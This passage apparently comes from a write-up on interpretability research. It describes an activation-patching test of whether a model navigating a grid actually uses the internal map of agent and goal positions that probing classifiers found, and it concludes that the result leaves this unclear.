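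A stronger test is to change the internal map and see whether the moves change with it. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This affected its moves only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing the activations in every layer at the grid tokens is much like showing the model a different grid, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the map the classifiers found.
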